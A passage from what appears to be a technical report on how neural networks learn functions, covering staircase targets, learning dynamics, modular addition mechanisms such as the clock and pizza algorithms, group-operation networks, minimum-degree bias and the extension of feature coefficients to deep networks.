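The general prediction of d^(leap − 1) steps, or d if that is larger, is a conjecture, and it covers nearly all choices of the target's nonzero coefficients. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of it for two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD on a class of targets with Gaussian inputs.

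They also trained a network of 300 sigmoid units on inputs of d = 100 bits. The target was the sum of x₁ and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits, each with coefficient 1. The test error dropped four times, with plateaus in between, as the network learned the terms in that order. The largest leap is 5, so the predicted time is of order d⁴, or 10⁸ steps. Their lower bound implies that a kernel method would need on the order of d¹⁴, or 10²⁸, examples or features.

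In the kernel limit, adding x₁ and x₁x₂ to a target would not change the learning curve for x₁x₂x₃. When the hidden units can change during training, the added terms make the x₁x₂x₃ coefficient grow earlier. In that case, the time at which a coefficient grows depends on the rest of the target as well as on its basis function, and a network may learn a function late only because the target lacked simpler terms that would have helped it learn that function sooner.

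### Trajectories of image classifiers

In 2022, Ma and colleagues measured such curves in much larger networks. They used the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The architectures included simple convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG-11, three ResNets and a vision transformer. The optimisers were SGD, AdamW and LARS, which scales the learning rate separately for each layer.

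No standard basis exists for photographs, so they built one from each trained network. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations on the test images and used a singular value decomposition to turn these activations into orthonormal functions. A second decomposition, applied to the output weights, selected the combinations that the trained classifier uses. Each basis function has one output per class. They then went back and calculated the coefficients at every epoch, or pass through the training data.

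Apart from small fluctuations, the five largest coefficients rose monotonically and then levelled off. In a random orthonormal basis, the coefficients on CIFAR-10 moved erratically between about −0.04 and 0.06. On CIFAR-100, the larger learning rates that gave better test accuracy also made the coefficient curves less regular, particularly in the first few epochs.

Part of this result follows from the construction. The two decompositions together amount to a singular value decomposition of the network's final outputs on the test images. Each coefficient therefore measures how much of one component of the final output is present at that point in training, and it ends at a positive singular value by design. If the network starts with small outputs, its coefficients must rise overall. The absence of large reversals along the way is a real finding. However, the curves cannot show whether the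 network is biased toward simple functions, because the basis has no independent measure of simplicity.

### Small initial weights

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin and colleagues describe what happens during the plateaus and drops in two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first, all the hidden units are dormant, meaning they add so little to the output that they do not affect each other. Training adjusts each dormant unit's weights to increase its own utility, which is the mean over inputs of the unit's output times the residual. Up to a constant factor, this utility is the term that links a unit to the data in mean-field theory. It is large if the unit aligns with basis functions that the network's output still lacks. A small unit changes direction faster than it grows. When one unit's weights reach a size of order 1, the unit becomes active and the error drops.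 The active units then adjust together until the error stops falling, which changes the residual and therefore the utilities of the remaining dormant units.

The wait before a drop depends on the initial size s of the weights. For a ReLU unit, the required accumulated utility is ln(1/s), which is 4.6 for s = 0.01 and 9.2 for s = 0.0001. For a unit that squares its input, it is 1/s − 1, so the same reduction in s raises it from 99 to 9,999. With very large initial weights, training approaches the kernel regime and the staircase disappears.

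Kunin and colleagues apply the theory to addition modulo p. They represent each integer by a cyclic shift of a fixed list of p numbers, called the template, and train a network whose units square their input. The theory predicts that the network learns the template's Fourier frequencies in decreasing order of amplitude. The minimum wait before the network learns a frequency is proportional to 1/amplitude³, so halving the amplitude makes the minimum wait eight times as long. In an experiment with p = 20 and amplitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order. In the usual one-hot encoding, where the template is a single 1 followed by zeros, all nonconstant frequencies have the same amplitude, so this rule does not predict which of them the network learns first.

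Their proof that the procedure matches gradient flow as the initial weights approach zero covers only diagonal linear networks, a simplified model in which each input has its own pair of weights. They also acknowledge that real loss curves do not always have visible steps.

### A model without hidden units

Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, remove the individual units altogether. (An ODE is an ordinary differential equation, and MLPs are networks of the kind in this report.) Their inputs are independent Gaussians with unequal variances. For a product of Hermite polynomials with degree α_i in input i, the model's coefficient is

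m_α = √λ_α b_α Π_i a_i^(α_i).

Here a_i is a single number that measures how strongly the first layer amplifies input i, b_α is an output weight, and λ_α is the approximate kernel eigenvalue from *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. Gradient flow then acts on a few numbers instead of thousands of weights.

For a linear target, the predicted learning time is approximately

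(1/√λ) ln(2/(λ^(1/4) a(0))),

where a(0) is the initial value of a_i. With a(0) = 0.1, eigenvalues of 0.01 and 0.0001 give times of about 41 and 530. The ratio is 13, whereas a fixed kernel would give a ratio of 100. Feature learning narrows the gap here but keeps the order. For quadratic targets, the time is proportional to 1/(√λ a(0)), so halving the initial scale doubles it, while a linear target takes only slightly longer. The model also predicts that a network learns the square of one input √2 times as fast as a product of two inputs with the same λ, and experiments confirmed this.

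The predicted loss curves were close to those of real networks for low-degree Hermite targets and roughly matched them for staircases of up to three terms. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* had already found that networks in the feature-learning regime learn Hermite polynomials of image data in the order of the kernel eigenvalues.

Turnbull and colleagues describe the agreement as surprising, since they did not derive the model from the network through controlled approximations. The model predicted the error well on a two-term staircase even though the real hidden units had clearly specialised, so a good fit to the error curve is no evidence that all the hidden units behave alike. The model was less accurate for targets where specialisation matters more.

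### Easy and hard directions with limited data

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies training that reuses a limited data set. The number of examples is a fixed multiple δ of the input dimension d, the inputs are Gaussian, and only the input weights change. Montanari and Wang divide the input directions the target depends on into easy and hard ones. For the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the direction x₁ + x₂ is easy and x₁ − x₂ is hard. Swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of x₁ − x₂ but leaves the target unchanged, so the labels contain no information about that sign.

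(The leap of this target depends on the axes. It is 1 in the original coordinates, but 2 if the sum and difference serve as coordinates, because x₁x₂ contains the square of the difference. For Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues suggest a version of the leap that does not change under rotation.)

Under suitable conditions, gradient descent finds the easy directions in a number of steps that does not grow with d. Montanari and Wang prove that no fixed number of steps is enough for the hard ones. Later progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. Above a threshold δ_NN, but not below it, the Hessian acquires a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. The error curves downwards along that eigenvector, so a tiny accidental alignment can grow.

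A test of the prediction used the target (v · x)² and a single hidden unit with GELU activation. The calculated threshold was about 6 examples per dimension, which agreed with simulations. The best known method for this problem needs only 0.5. Starting the unit from a direction estimated by that method, instead of a random one, reduced the data requirement about fivefold. The initial direction, as well as the initial scale, can therefore determine whether a coefficient grows at all.

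At 17.5 examples per dimension, the training error fell first, while the unit remained almost unaligned with v. Much later, the alignment rose and the gap between training and test error closed, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Montanari and Wang prove the result about the Hessian, but use a heuristic argument and simulations to link it to the later course of training.

### Changing the optimiser

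The information exponent describes training with small online steps on the squared error. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, show that a larger learning rate can remove the obstacle. In one of their algorithms, each new example first adds ηyφ(w · x) to the output weight a, and the same example then updates the input weights w. The gradient for w contains a times the label y, so it now includes a term proportional to ηy².

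Squaring the label can lower the information exponent. For example, h₃ has exponent 3, but its square has a component on h₂ and so has exponent 2. If η is large enough for the y² term to dominate the original term, the number of examples needed falls from order d² to nearly order d. This advantage disappears when η is small.

Two gradient steps on the same batch have a similar effect. The relevant quantity is then the generative exponent, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. With suitable learning rates, reusing a batch lets the network learn any polynomial of one direction from a number of examples nearly linear in d. So how hard a function seems to learn may depend on the optimiser, even with the same network and data distribution.

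Squaring the label does not help with a parity, because its square is always 1. For a parity of four out of 35 bits, the leap estimate for online SGD is about 35³, or 43,000 new examples, ignoring constants. The networks of Göring and colleagues learned this parity from at most 1,000 examples, but training reused those examples for up to 7.5 million steps.

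## Do the coefficients identify the computation inside the network?

Two networks with the same feature coefficients give the same outputs on inputs from q, but they may compute those outputs in different ways. Addition modulo p is a good test of how much we can learn about the computation from the coefficients, because researchers have reverse-engineered many networks that learned it.

### How waves add numbers

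The network receives two integers, s and t, and has one output for each possible answer c from 0 to p − 1. The input encodes s and t as a list of 2p numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at position s of the first half and a 1 at position t of the second half. A hidden unit's weighted sum is therefore u_s + v_t, where u and v are its weights on the two halves.

Suppose that u and v are both waves of frequency k. With ω = 2πk/p,

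u_s = cos(ωs + φ) and v_t = cos(ωt + ψ).

If the activation function squares its input, the activation contains the product 2u_s v_t, which a trigonometric identity splits in two:

2 cos(ωs + φ) cos(ωt + ψ) = cos(ω(s + t) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(s − t) + φ − ψ).

The wave in s + t repeats every p steps, so it has the same value whether or not the sum has wrapped around. If each unit has an output weight of cos(ωc + φ + ψ) for each answer c, and we add up many units with the same frequency and evenly spread phases φ and ψ, the waves in s + t combine into a multiple of cos(ω(s + t − c)) and the other parts of the activations cancel. The output is then highest for the correct answer.

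With a single frequency, some wrong answers come close to the correct one. Adding frequencies widens the gap, as this example for p = 5 shows:

| s + t − c (mod 5) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with k = 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Wave with k = 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Sum | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes this as a majority vote among the frequencies. If the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, subtracting its average, 1/p, leaves 2/p times the sum of all the waves. Every frequency therefore contributes equally to the centered target's mean square.

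### What mean-field theory predicts

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated how the hidden units' weights should be distributed for this task. Their networks square the weighted sums, and training uses all p² pairs of integers, weight decay and added noise. The negative log-probability of one unit's input weights is a sum over frequencies. Up to a constant, the term for frequency k is p times

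½(|u_k|² + |v_k|²) − g(1 − m)² |u_k|² |v_k|² + (γ/6)(|u_k|⁶ + |v_k|⁶).

Here |u_k| and |v_k| are the amplitudes of the unit's two waves, and m is the fraction of the target that the average network has learned, which by symmetry is the same for every frequency. The first part is ordinary weight decay. The second part comes from the data and favours units that have the same frequency in both halves of their weights. Its strength g is proportional to 1/σ⁴, where σ² is the noise variance. The last part is extra weight decay, which keeps the second part from making ever larger weights ever more probable.

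Ordinary weight decay always dominates near zero, so small amplitudes remain a local optimum at any noise level. As the noise falls, a second optimum appears at large amplitudes. For p = 401 and 1,000 hidden units, it begins to matter at σ² ≈ 0.227. In the parity theory, by contrast, small weights become unstable below the critical noise level.

Between that point and σ² ≈ 0.175, the theory predicts a mixture of small and large amplitudes, which Rubin and colleagues compare to droplets forming in a vapour. If too many amplitudes became large at once, the remaining error 1 − m would shrink and large amplitudes would lose their advantage. The mixture therefore shifts gradually, and m rises from 0 to about 0.3. Even a small m is enough for correct answers, because the average output is m times the target, so it is highest where the target is highest.

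Before the transition, the network behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. That kernel has the same eigenvalue for all (p − 1)² products of a nonconstant wave in s and a nonconstant wave in t, but the target uses only the p − 1 products with matching frequencies (counting waves in complex form), or 400 out of 160,000 for p = 401. Regression with this kernel therefore needs on the order of p² examples, essentially the whole addition table, so it can memorise sums but not generalise from them.

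The theory for modular addition does not directly show the switch from memorising to generalising, because training on all pairs leaves none for testing. Rubin and colleagues solved the theory's equations numerically and found the results consistent with the cosine weights that Andrey Gromov had reported in trained networks.

Their own training experiments used a different target, a linear function plus a small cubic Hermite term. They trained 200 networks at each system size, starting with 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. The predicted weight distribution matched the measured one better as the system grew, and the cubic coefficient began to grow near σ² = 0.18. A fixed kernel would have needed about 500,000 examples. In another experiment with 600 examples, networks with 700 hidden units showed a late, sharp drop in test error, the usual sign of grokking.

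Researchers still disagree about whether grokking is generally a transition of this type. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that other researchers explain it as slow relaxation, like that of a glass, and that a delayed improvement alone does not establish the type of transition.

### Does the theory provide the mechanism for free?

Before this theory, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered a small transformer that adds modulo p and found that it used trigonometric identities. Dmitry and Lauren argue that even without that work, a mean-field analysis would have supplied the same interpretation "for free".

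Much of this is correct. The waves can be derived from a symmetry of the task, without looking inside a trained network. Shifting s or t shifts the answer by the same amount. Although the theory averages over the output weights, they are easy to recover. A unit's mean output weight is proportional to its overlap with the missing part of the target. For answer c, this overlap is proportional to cos(ωc + φ + ψ), which is the output weight that makes the waves in s + t reinforce each other.

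But the analysis depends on choices that make the mechanism easier to find. Squaring a sum produces products automatically, so the activation function already contains the key step. Rubin and colleagues also chose the extra weight decay so that the frequencies would separate. As a result, a unit's frequencies are independent of each other in the theory, and one unit can have several, unlike the single-frequency units of trained networks. (For a more natural form of weight decay, Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results from an approximate calculation.)

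Dmitry and Lauren go further and write that experiments have confirmed the explanation of modular addition to extremely high precision, and that the theory predicts the fraction of the data at which generalisation begins. However, the precise comparisons in the 2023 paper were for the cubic target, and its theory of modular addition assumes training on the full addition table. Dmitry and Lauren acknowledge in a footnote that the theoretical network and Nanda's transformer use different versions of the mechanism.

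### The clock and the pizza

Those two versions come from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of small transformers that add modulo 59. Both place the integers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. To add angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, as in cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

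The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. For example, 1 + 0, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 all equal 1 on a clock. Their midpoints are at angles of 15°, 195° and 15°, on one line through the centre. Doubling each angle gives 30° in all three cases. The network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos θ| − |sin θ| is close to cos 2θ and two ReLU units can produce an absolute value. The midpoint's distance from the centre is 0.97 for the first two pairs but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. If two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, the midpoint is the centre, which has no angle.

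For a single frequency, the two algorithms give these scores for answer c:

| Algorithm | Score for answer c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(ω(s + t − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(ω(s − t)/2)\| cos(ω(s + t − c)) |

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the length of the midpoint. Networks compensate for short midpoints by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually are not at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 91% with three circles.

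Two tests distinguished the algorithms. In the first, on the network with one circle, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance of the scores and the clock formula about 75%. The second compared how the scores respond to small changes in the internal representations of s and t. Since a midpoint depends equally on both numbers, the two responses should be nearly the same in a pizza network. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in a pizza network and 0.33 in a clock network.

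A small change in the architecture can change which algorithm a network learns. Attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position influences another, can help a network multiply. When Zhong and colleagues varied its strength from none to normal, the learned algorithm changed quite abruptly from the pizza to the clock. In wider networks, this change required stronger attention. Many other networks solved the task without arranging the integers in circles.

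### Could the coefficients tell them apart?

The two algorithms give the same answers, but their scores are different functions of s and t, so their feature coefficients differ. In a pure clock, all of the mean square score is on the wave in s + t. Expanding the pizza's extra factor in cosines shows that, for large odd p, the pizza has about 81% of its mean square score on that wave and another 18% on waves of twice the frequency that depend on s alone or t alone.

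This identifies the algorithm only if clock and pizza are the only candidates. A network that computed the clock's wave by multiplication and added the single-number waves separately would match 99% of the pizza's mean square score without forming a midpoint. The difference between the clock's and the pizza's coefficients disappears if the analyst expands the final answers instead of the scores, or if training forces the scores to match a fixed target exactly. To rule out such alternatives, an analyst has to examine the internal representations, as Zhong and colleagues did when they compared responses to s and t.

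Even with full access to the weights, researchers disagree on how different the two algorithms are. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues verified the doubling step by trying all inputs but did not explain how the hidden units perform it. The paper interprets the units as performing a form of numerical integration, approximating an integral with a sum over many phases.

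*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks implement the same more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In this account, each unit responds to roughly evenly spaced integers. For example, when p = 59, a unit with frequency 15 has peaks 59/15 ≈ 3.9 apart, so if it responds strongly to one integer, it also responds strongly to the integers 4 above and 4 below. Whether two networks perform "the same computation" therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

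### Networks that learn group operations

Addition modulo p is a simple group operation, a rule that combines two elements of a set into a third. A harder example is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. For S₅, irreducible representations replace the Fourier modes. Each one assigns a matrix to every element, and the matrix for a combination of two elements is the product of their matrices. The entries of these matrices, suitably scaled, form an orthonormal basis for functions on the group.

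In 2023, two teams explained the same type of network in different ways. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found that each hidden unit uses entries from only one representation, and concluded that the network multiplies matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* found that a unit's weights are nearly constant over certain blocks of the group, called cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to position 2. It concluded that the network works with cosets, but warned that more than one theory can fit the same observations.

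*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found both patterns in every network it examined, but showed that neither explains how the units work together. In this account, a network that uses the standard representation of S₅ learns five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each element of the group permutes them. The network needs at least one hidden unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and the units' combined output is highest at the correct answer.

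This also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 units.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each of them into a program that proves a lower limit on a network's accuracy. A program that relies on a good explanation can skip many inputs and still prove a high limit. They trained 100 networks on S₅:

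| Method | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average of 50.4% hides a split. The limit was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for nearly all the rest. Many of the failures deviated from the explanation, for instance because some of the 25 pairs were missing. (A limit of zero does not prove an explanation wrong, since the program may be too pessimistic.)

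All 100 networks solved the task, and all their units used a single representation, so the basis functions that appear in the units do not determine the computation. Wu and colleagues made progress by examining which combination of entries each unit uses and how the combinations in different units are related, information that the output's coefficients do not contain.

Intervening on a network may not identify its computation either. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that could not be using cosets, they got qualitatively similar results.

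### Does the function determine the weights?

If only one distribution of weights could produce a given function, the coefficients would identify the computation. Xodarev (2025), in *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*, states a theorem of this kind for infinitely wide two-layer networks, whose hidden units are described by a probability distribution over their input weights w, bias b and output weight a. Two such distributions produce the same function under q exactly when they agree after we ignore units with zero output weight and treat units as identical if a symmetry of the activation function relates them. For tanh, for example, reversing the signs of w, b and a leaves a unit's contribution to the network's output unchanged.

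The theorem requires the activation function to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, but not a polynomial. The distributions must belong to a class in which a finite set of moments distinguishes them. The proof also relies on inputs that can occur anywhere in the input space, so it does not cover inputs that are bits.

These conditions rule out both of the activation functions in the main examples so far. ReLU is not analytic, and squaring is a polynomial. In both cases, units with different weights can compute the same function everywhere:

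- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) both equal x₁ + x₂.
- (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² equals 2x₁² + 2x₂².

The theorem is too strong even when its conditions hold. For example, two layers whose units all share the same w and b can have different output weights a. In the first layer, every unit has a = 2. In the second, half of the units have a = 1 and half have a = 3. The layers compute the same function because only the average output weight matters, yet no symmetry turns one distribution into the other. Restricting the theorem to distributions that can be distinguished by their moments does not exclude this example, because the mean of a² is 4 in the first layer and 5 in the second.

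The proof fails where it uses the density of products of certain functions of the weights. Two networks that compute the same function must agree on the averages of those functions of the weights, but they can disagree on the averages of the products. At most, the function a network computes can determine the total output weight for each combination of w and b, but not how that weight is divided among the units. Mean-field theory can predict a specific distribution only because it also uses the prior and the training noise.

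### Inputs that never occurred in training

The coefficients determine the function itself only on inputs that q can produce. If x₄ is always +1 in training, then x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃x₄ are equal on every input from q, so they have the same coefficients. But they disagree on every input where x₄ is −1. No amount of training data from q can show which of them a network has learned.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) asked which extension networks learn. Of the many that fit the training data exactly, the minimum-degree interpolator is the simplest in the sense that it has the smallest possible sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, then at the next highest, and so on, with coefficients measured over the full set of inputs. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*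 (2024) proves that this function never depends on an input that was fixed at +1 in training, because replacing that input with 1 lowers the degree. In the example, the minimum-degree interpolator is x₁x₂x₃.

Abbe and colleagues prove that, for suitable activation functions, wide networks with fixed random hidden units approach this function as the number of inputs d grows. The squared overlap of a random unit with a parity of degree k is of order d^(−k), so a high-degree parity requires large output weights. Gradient descent started from zero output weights finds the solution with the smallest output weights, so it favours low-degree parities.

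They also trained transformers on 15 bits. In one task, the target was x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁, and every training input satisfied x₁x₂x₃ = 1, so each product of two of these bits equaled the third. The transformers learned a function close to the minimum-degree interpolator, x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers and two-layer networks with mean-field scaling had a weaker bias toward low-degree terms, and the functions they learned could retain some of the higher-degree terms. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the theory to inputs that are not bits, but finds that the bias can fail to hold unless the features are small.

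The choice of x₁x₂x₃ over x₁x₂x₃x₄ is less clear for ReLU. Abbe and colleagues' estimates for random ReLU units with biases put the squared overlaps at degrees 3 and 4 at the same order, d^(−4), so neither has a strong advantage. Without biases, the preference reverses, because a sum of ReLU units then has a coefficient of zero on x₁x₂x₃ over the full set of inputs. Suppose such a network equals x₁x₂x₃ whenever x₄ = +1. The mean of its output times x₁x₂x₃ is 1 on that half of the inputs, so it must be −1 on the other half to give zero overall. The network's coefficient on x₁x₂x₃x₄ is therefore 1. The networks in the earlier sections' four-bit parity experiments are also sums of ReLU units without biases, so they would extend the function in the opposite way to the transformers.

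A preference for low degrees can also cause large errors. Suppose a network has to learn the parity of four bits from the five inputs with at most one −1. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3, which is correct on all five. It gives −7 instead of +1 when all four bits are −1. Its mean squared error over all 16 inputs is 14, while a network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1. Abbe and colleagues use this effect to explain why networks often fail on problems longer than those in their training data.

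Coefficients can still reveal how the network extends its function to new inputs if the analyst measures the coefficients under a wider distribution than the training distribution. Abbe and colleagues did this by averaging over all inputs, including those they had withheld from training. The method requires knowing which new inputs might occur.

### Strong features and useful features

Researchers often use changes in a network's hidden layers as evidence that it has learned something useful. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature strength, which is how much the network's internal representation changes during training, from feature quality, which is how much the learned features improve performance on new data. The paper measures feature quality as the test error of the network's initial neural tangent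 kernel minus that of the trained network.

The researchers compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones. A network can't generalise from randomly shuffled labels, so a good measure of feature quality should clearly separate the two groups.

Changes in the neural tangent kernel did not separate them for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. For a fully connected network trained on staircase functions, a difference appeared at around 3,000 examples. It disappeared when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, although the test error hardly changed.

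Another measure uses feature coefficients in an adapted basis, the eigenfunctions of the last hidden layer's kernel. It squares the network's coefficient on each eigenfunction and counts how many eigenfunctions account for 95% of the total. A small count is supposed to indicate strong feature learning, but this measure also failed to distinguish correct labels from shuffled ones, on both the photographs and the staircase functions. It measures how compactly a network uses its own features, and a network can express a useless function just as compactly as a useful one.

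A third measure, based on how much of a layer's space each feature occupies alone, worked somewhat better. With 20,000 examples of a staircase function, it showed a few dominant features in the first layer for correct labels but not for shuffled ones. It was misleading in the last layer, where it showed a few dominant features for the network with shuffled labels (test error 6.4) but not for the one with correct labels (test error 0.0000002).

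The coefficient on a known target avoids this problem if the analyst measures it on held-out inputs, because it then determines part of the test error. However, it measures the quality of the network's function, not how much the hidden units changed to produce it. A network can generalise well with hardly any change in its features if the initial kernel already suits the task.

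## Does the method carry over to deep networks and natural data?

The examples so far have mostly involved one hidden layer and inputs from a simple distribution, such as random bits. A network that labels photographs or continues text has many layers, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of its inputs. Its output is still a function of the input, so it has an expansion in any orthonormal basis if its mean square is finite. However, a coefficient equals the average alignment of a layer's hidden units only if that layer feeds the output linearly. Natural data also have no standard basis.

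### The last hidden layer

The last hidden layer of a deep network usually does feed the output linearly. If h_i(x) is the activation of unit i in that layer, then

f(x) = b + Σ_i a_i h_i(x).

Multiplying by χ_A and averaging over inputs gives

m_A = Σ_i a_i E[h_i(x) χ_A(x)]

for every basis function except the constant, whose coefficient also includes b. This is the identity for two-layer networks again. Its derivation never used the formula for a unit's activation, so it does not matter how many layers lie below.

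A classifier has one output per class, and each output has its own coefficients. The identity applies to the class scores but not to the probabilities, because the step from scores to probabilities is nonlinear. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, and most transformers divide this total by its standard deviation on the current input before applying the output weights. The identity holds for the values after this division but not for what each layer adds, because the divisor depends on all the layers together.

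### Units in earlier layers

A small network with two hidden layers shows what goes wrong further down. Its inputs are four fair bits, and its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄), h₄ = ReLU(−x₃ − x₄).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 2 if the first two bits agree and 0 if they differ, so it equals 1 + x₁x₂. The second layer receives s = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 2, which is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Its two units compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), and the network outputs their sum minus 1. The output is +1 if the two products agree and −1 if they differ, so the network computes four-bit parity exactly.

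| Layer | Each unit's overlap with the parity | Network's coefficient after removing one unit | Total of the drops from removing each unit separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the second layer, the two overlaps add up to the coefficient of 1, as they must under the identity. The first-layer units have no overlap with the target, because each depends on only two of the four bits, but removing any one of them halves the coefficient. These drops add up to 2, twice the coefficient, so a unit's drop cannot be its share of the coefficient.

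The reason is that a first-layer unit has no fixed output weight. Let g_i(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to h_i, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that unit. In the last hidden layer, g_i is the constant a_i. In the first layer of the example, it is +1 when s is positive and −1 when s is negative, so it depends on all four bits. If all the later layers use ReLU and have no biases, doubling every activation in a layer doubles the output, and an exact formula survives:

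m_A = Σ_i E[g_i(x) h_i(x) χ_A(x)].

But g_i now stays inside the average and depends on the other units, so a unit's term in this sum no longer measures how well its own activation aligns with χ_A.

Depth can also improve alignment. In this example, the first layer has already computed the products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, so the parity accounts for 1/4 of the second-layer units' mean square activation. For a ReLU unit that reads the bits directly, it accounts for at most 1/32.

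### Inputs that change during training

One might treat each layer as a small network and expand it in a basis for its inputs. These inputs are rarely independent, even if the inputs to the whole network are. In the example, h₁ and h₂ are never positive at the same time.

Their distribution also changes during training. Suppose the first unit starts as ReLU(x₁ + x₂/2) and its second weight grows from 1/2 to 1. Its mean activation stays at 0.5, but its variance doubles from 0.375 to 0.75. A basis function that standardised this activation at the start would have a mean square of 2 by the end. The analyst would have to keep rebuilding the basis during training, and coefficients from different times would refer to different functions. Expanding every unit in functions of the original input avoids this because q stays the same, but units in deep layers may then have long and complicated expansions.

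The same dependence between layers makes mean-field theory hard to extend. The theory relies on independent units, but in a deeper network the second layer's weights have to suit what the first layer learned. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose a way to describe this dependence. They compared deep networks trained from different initial weights and found that, as width increases, the activations at each layer become nearly the same up to a rotation, and the next layer's weights rotate with them.

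In their model, the units of each layer are independent draws from a common distribution once this rotation is undone. They prove that every layer of such a network has a deterministic kernel in the infinite-width limit. They also trained image classifiers with fixed spatial filters on CIFAR-10, then replaced the learned weights with random draws from Gaussian distributions with the same covariances. When the networks were wide enough, those with resampled weights classified images about as accurately as the trained ones.

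If two trained networks differ only by a rotation of the hidden layer, the overlap of an individual hidden unit with χ_A depends partly on initialisation. The sum of squared overlaps over the layer, Σ_i E[h_i(x) χ_A(x)]², is better for comparing the networks because rotations don't change it. It measures how strongly the layer represents χ_A, but not how later layers use it.

### Images and text have no standard basis

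Analysts know the distribution of photographs or sentences only through samples. Neighbouring pixels and words are strongly correlated, so products of one-variable functions are not orthogonal. A vocabulary also has no natural order, so one-variable functions such as waves and polynomials are not meaningful for words.

The samples are also small compared with the space of simple functions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which form 307,720 different products of two pixels (counting squares). The training set has only 60,000 images, so for any quadratic function, infinitely many others take the same values on every training image. The images alone therefore cannot determine which quadratic function best approximates a network, and getting a single answer requires a further assumption about q.

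### Eigenfunctions of the last layer

A basis that comes from the network avoids the need for a formula for q. Ma and colleagues built theirs from a classifier's final outputs. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, instead use the kernel of the last hidden layer, Σ_i h_i(x)h_i(x′). They run the network on n inputs, calculate the matrix of average products h_i h_j, and find its eigenvectors u_k and eigenvalues s_k. The functions

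e_k(x) = Σ_i u_ki h_i(x)/√s_k

are then approximately orthonormal under q. Because they are formulas and not just lists of values, they also apply to new images, so Nam and colleagues can measure them on test data.

The effective number measures how many of the leading eigenfunctions a network needs to express its outputs. It was 10.0 for two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the numbers were 99.7 and 99.4.

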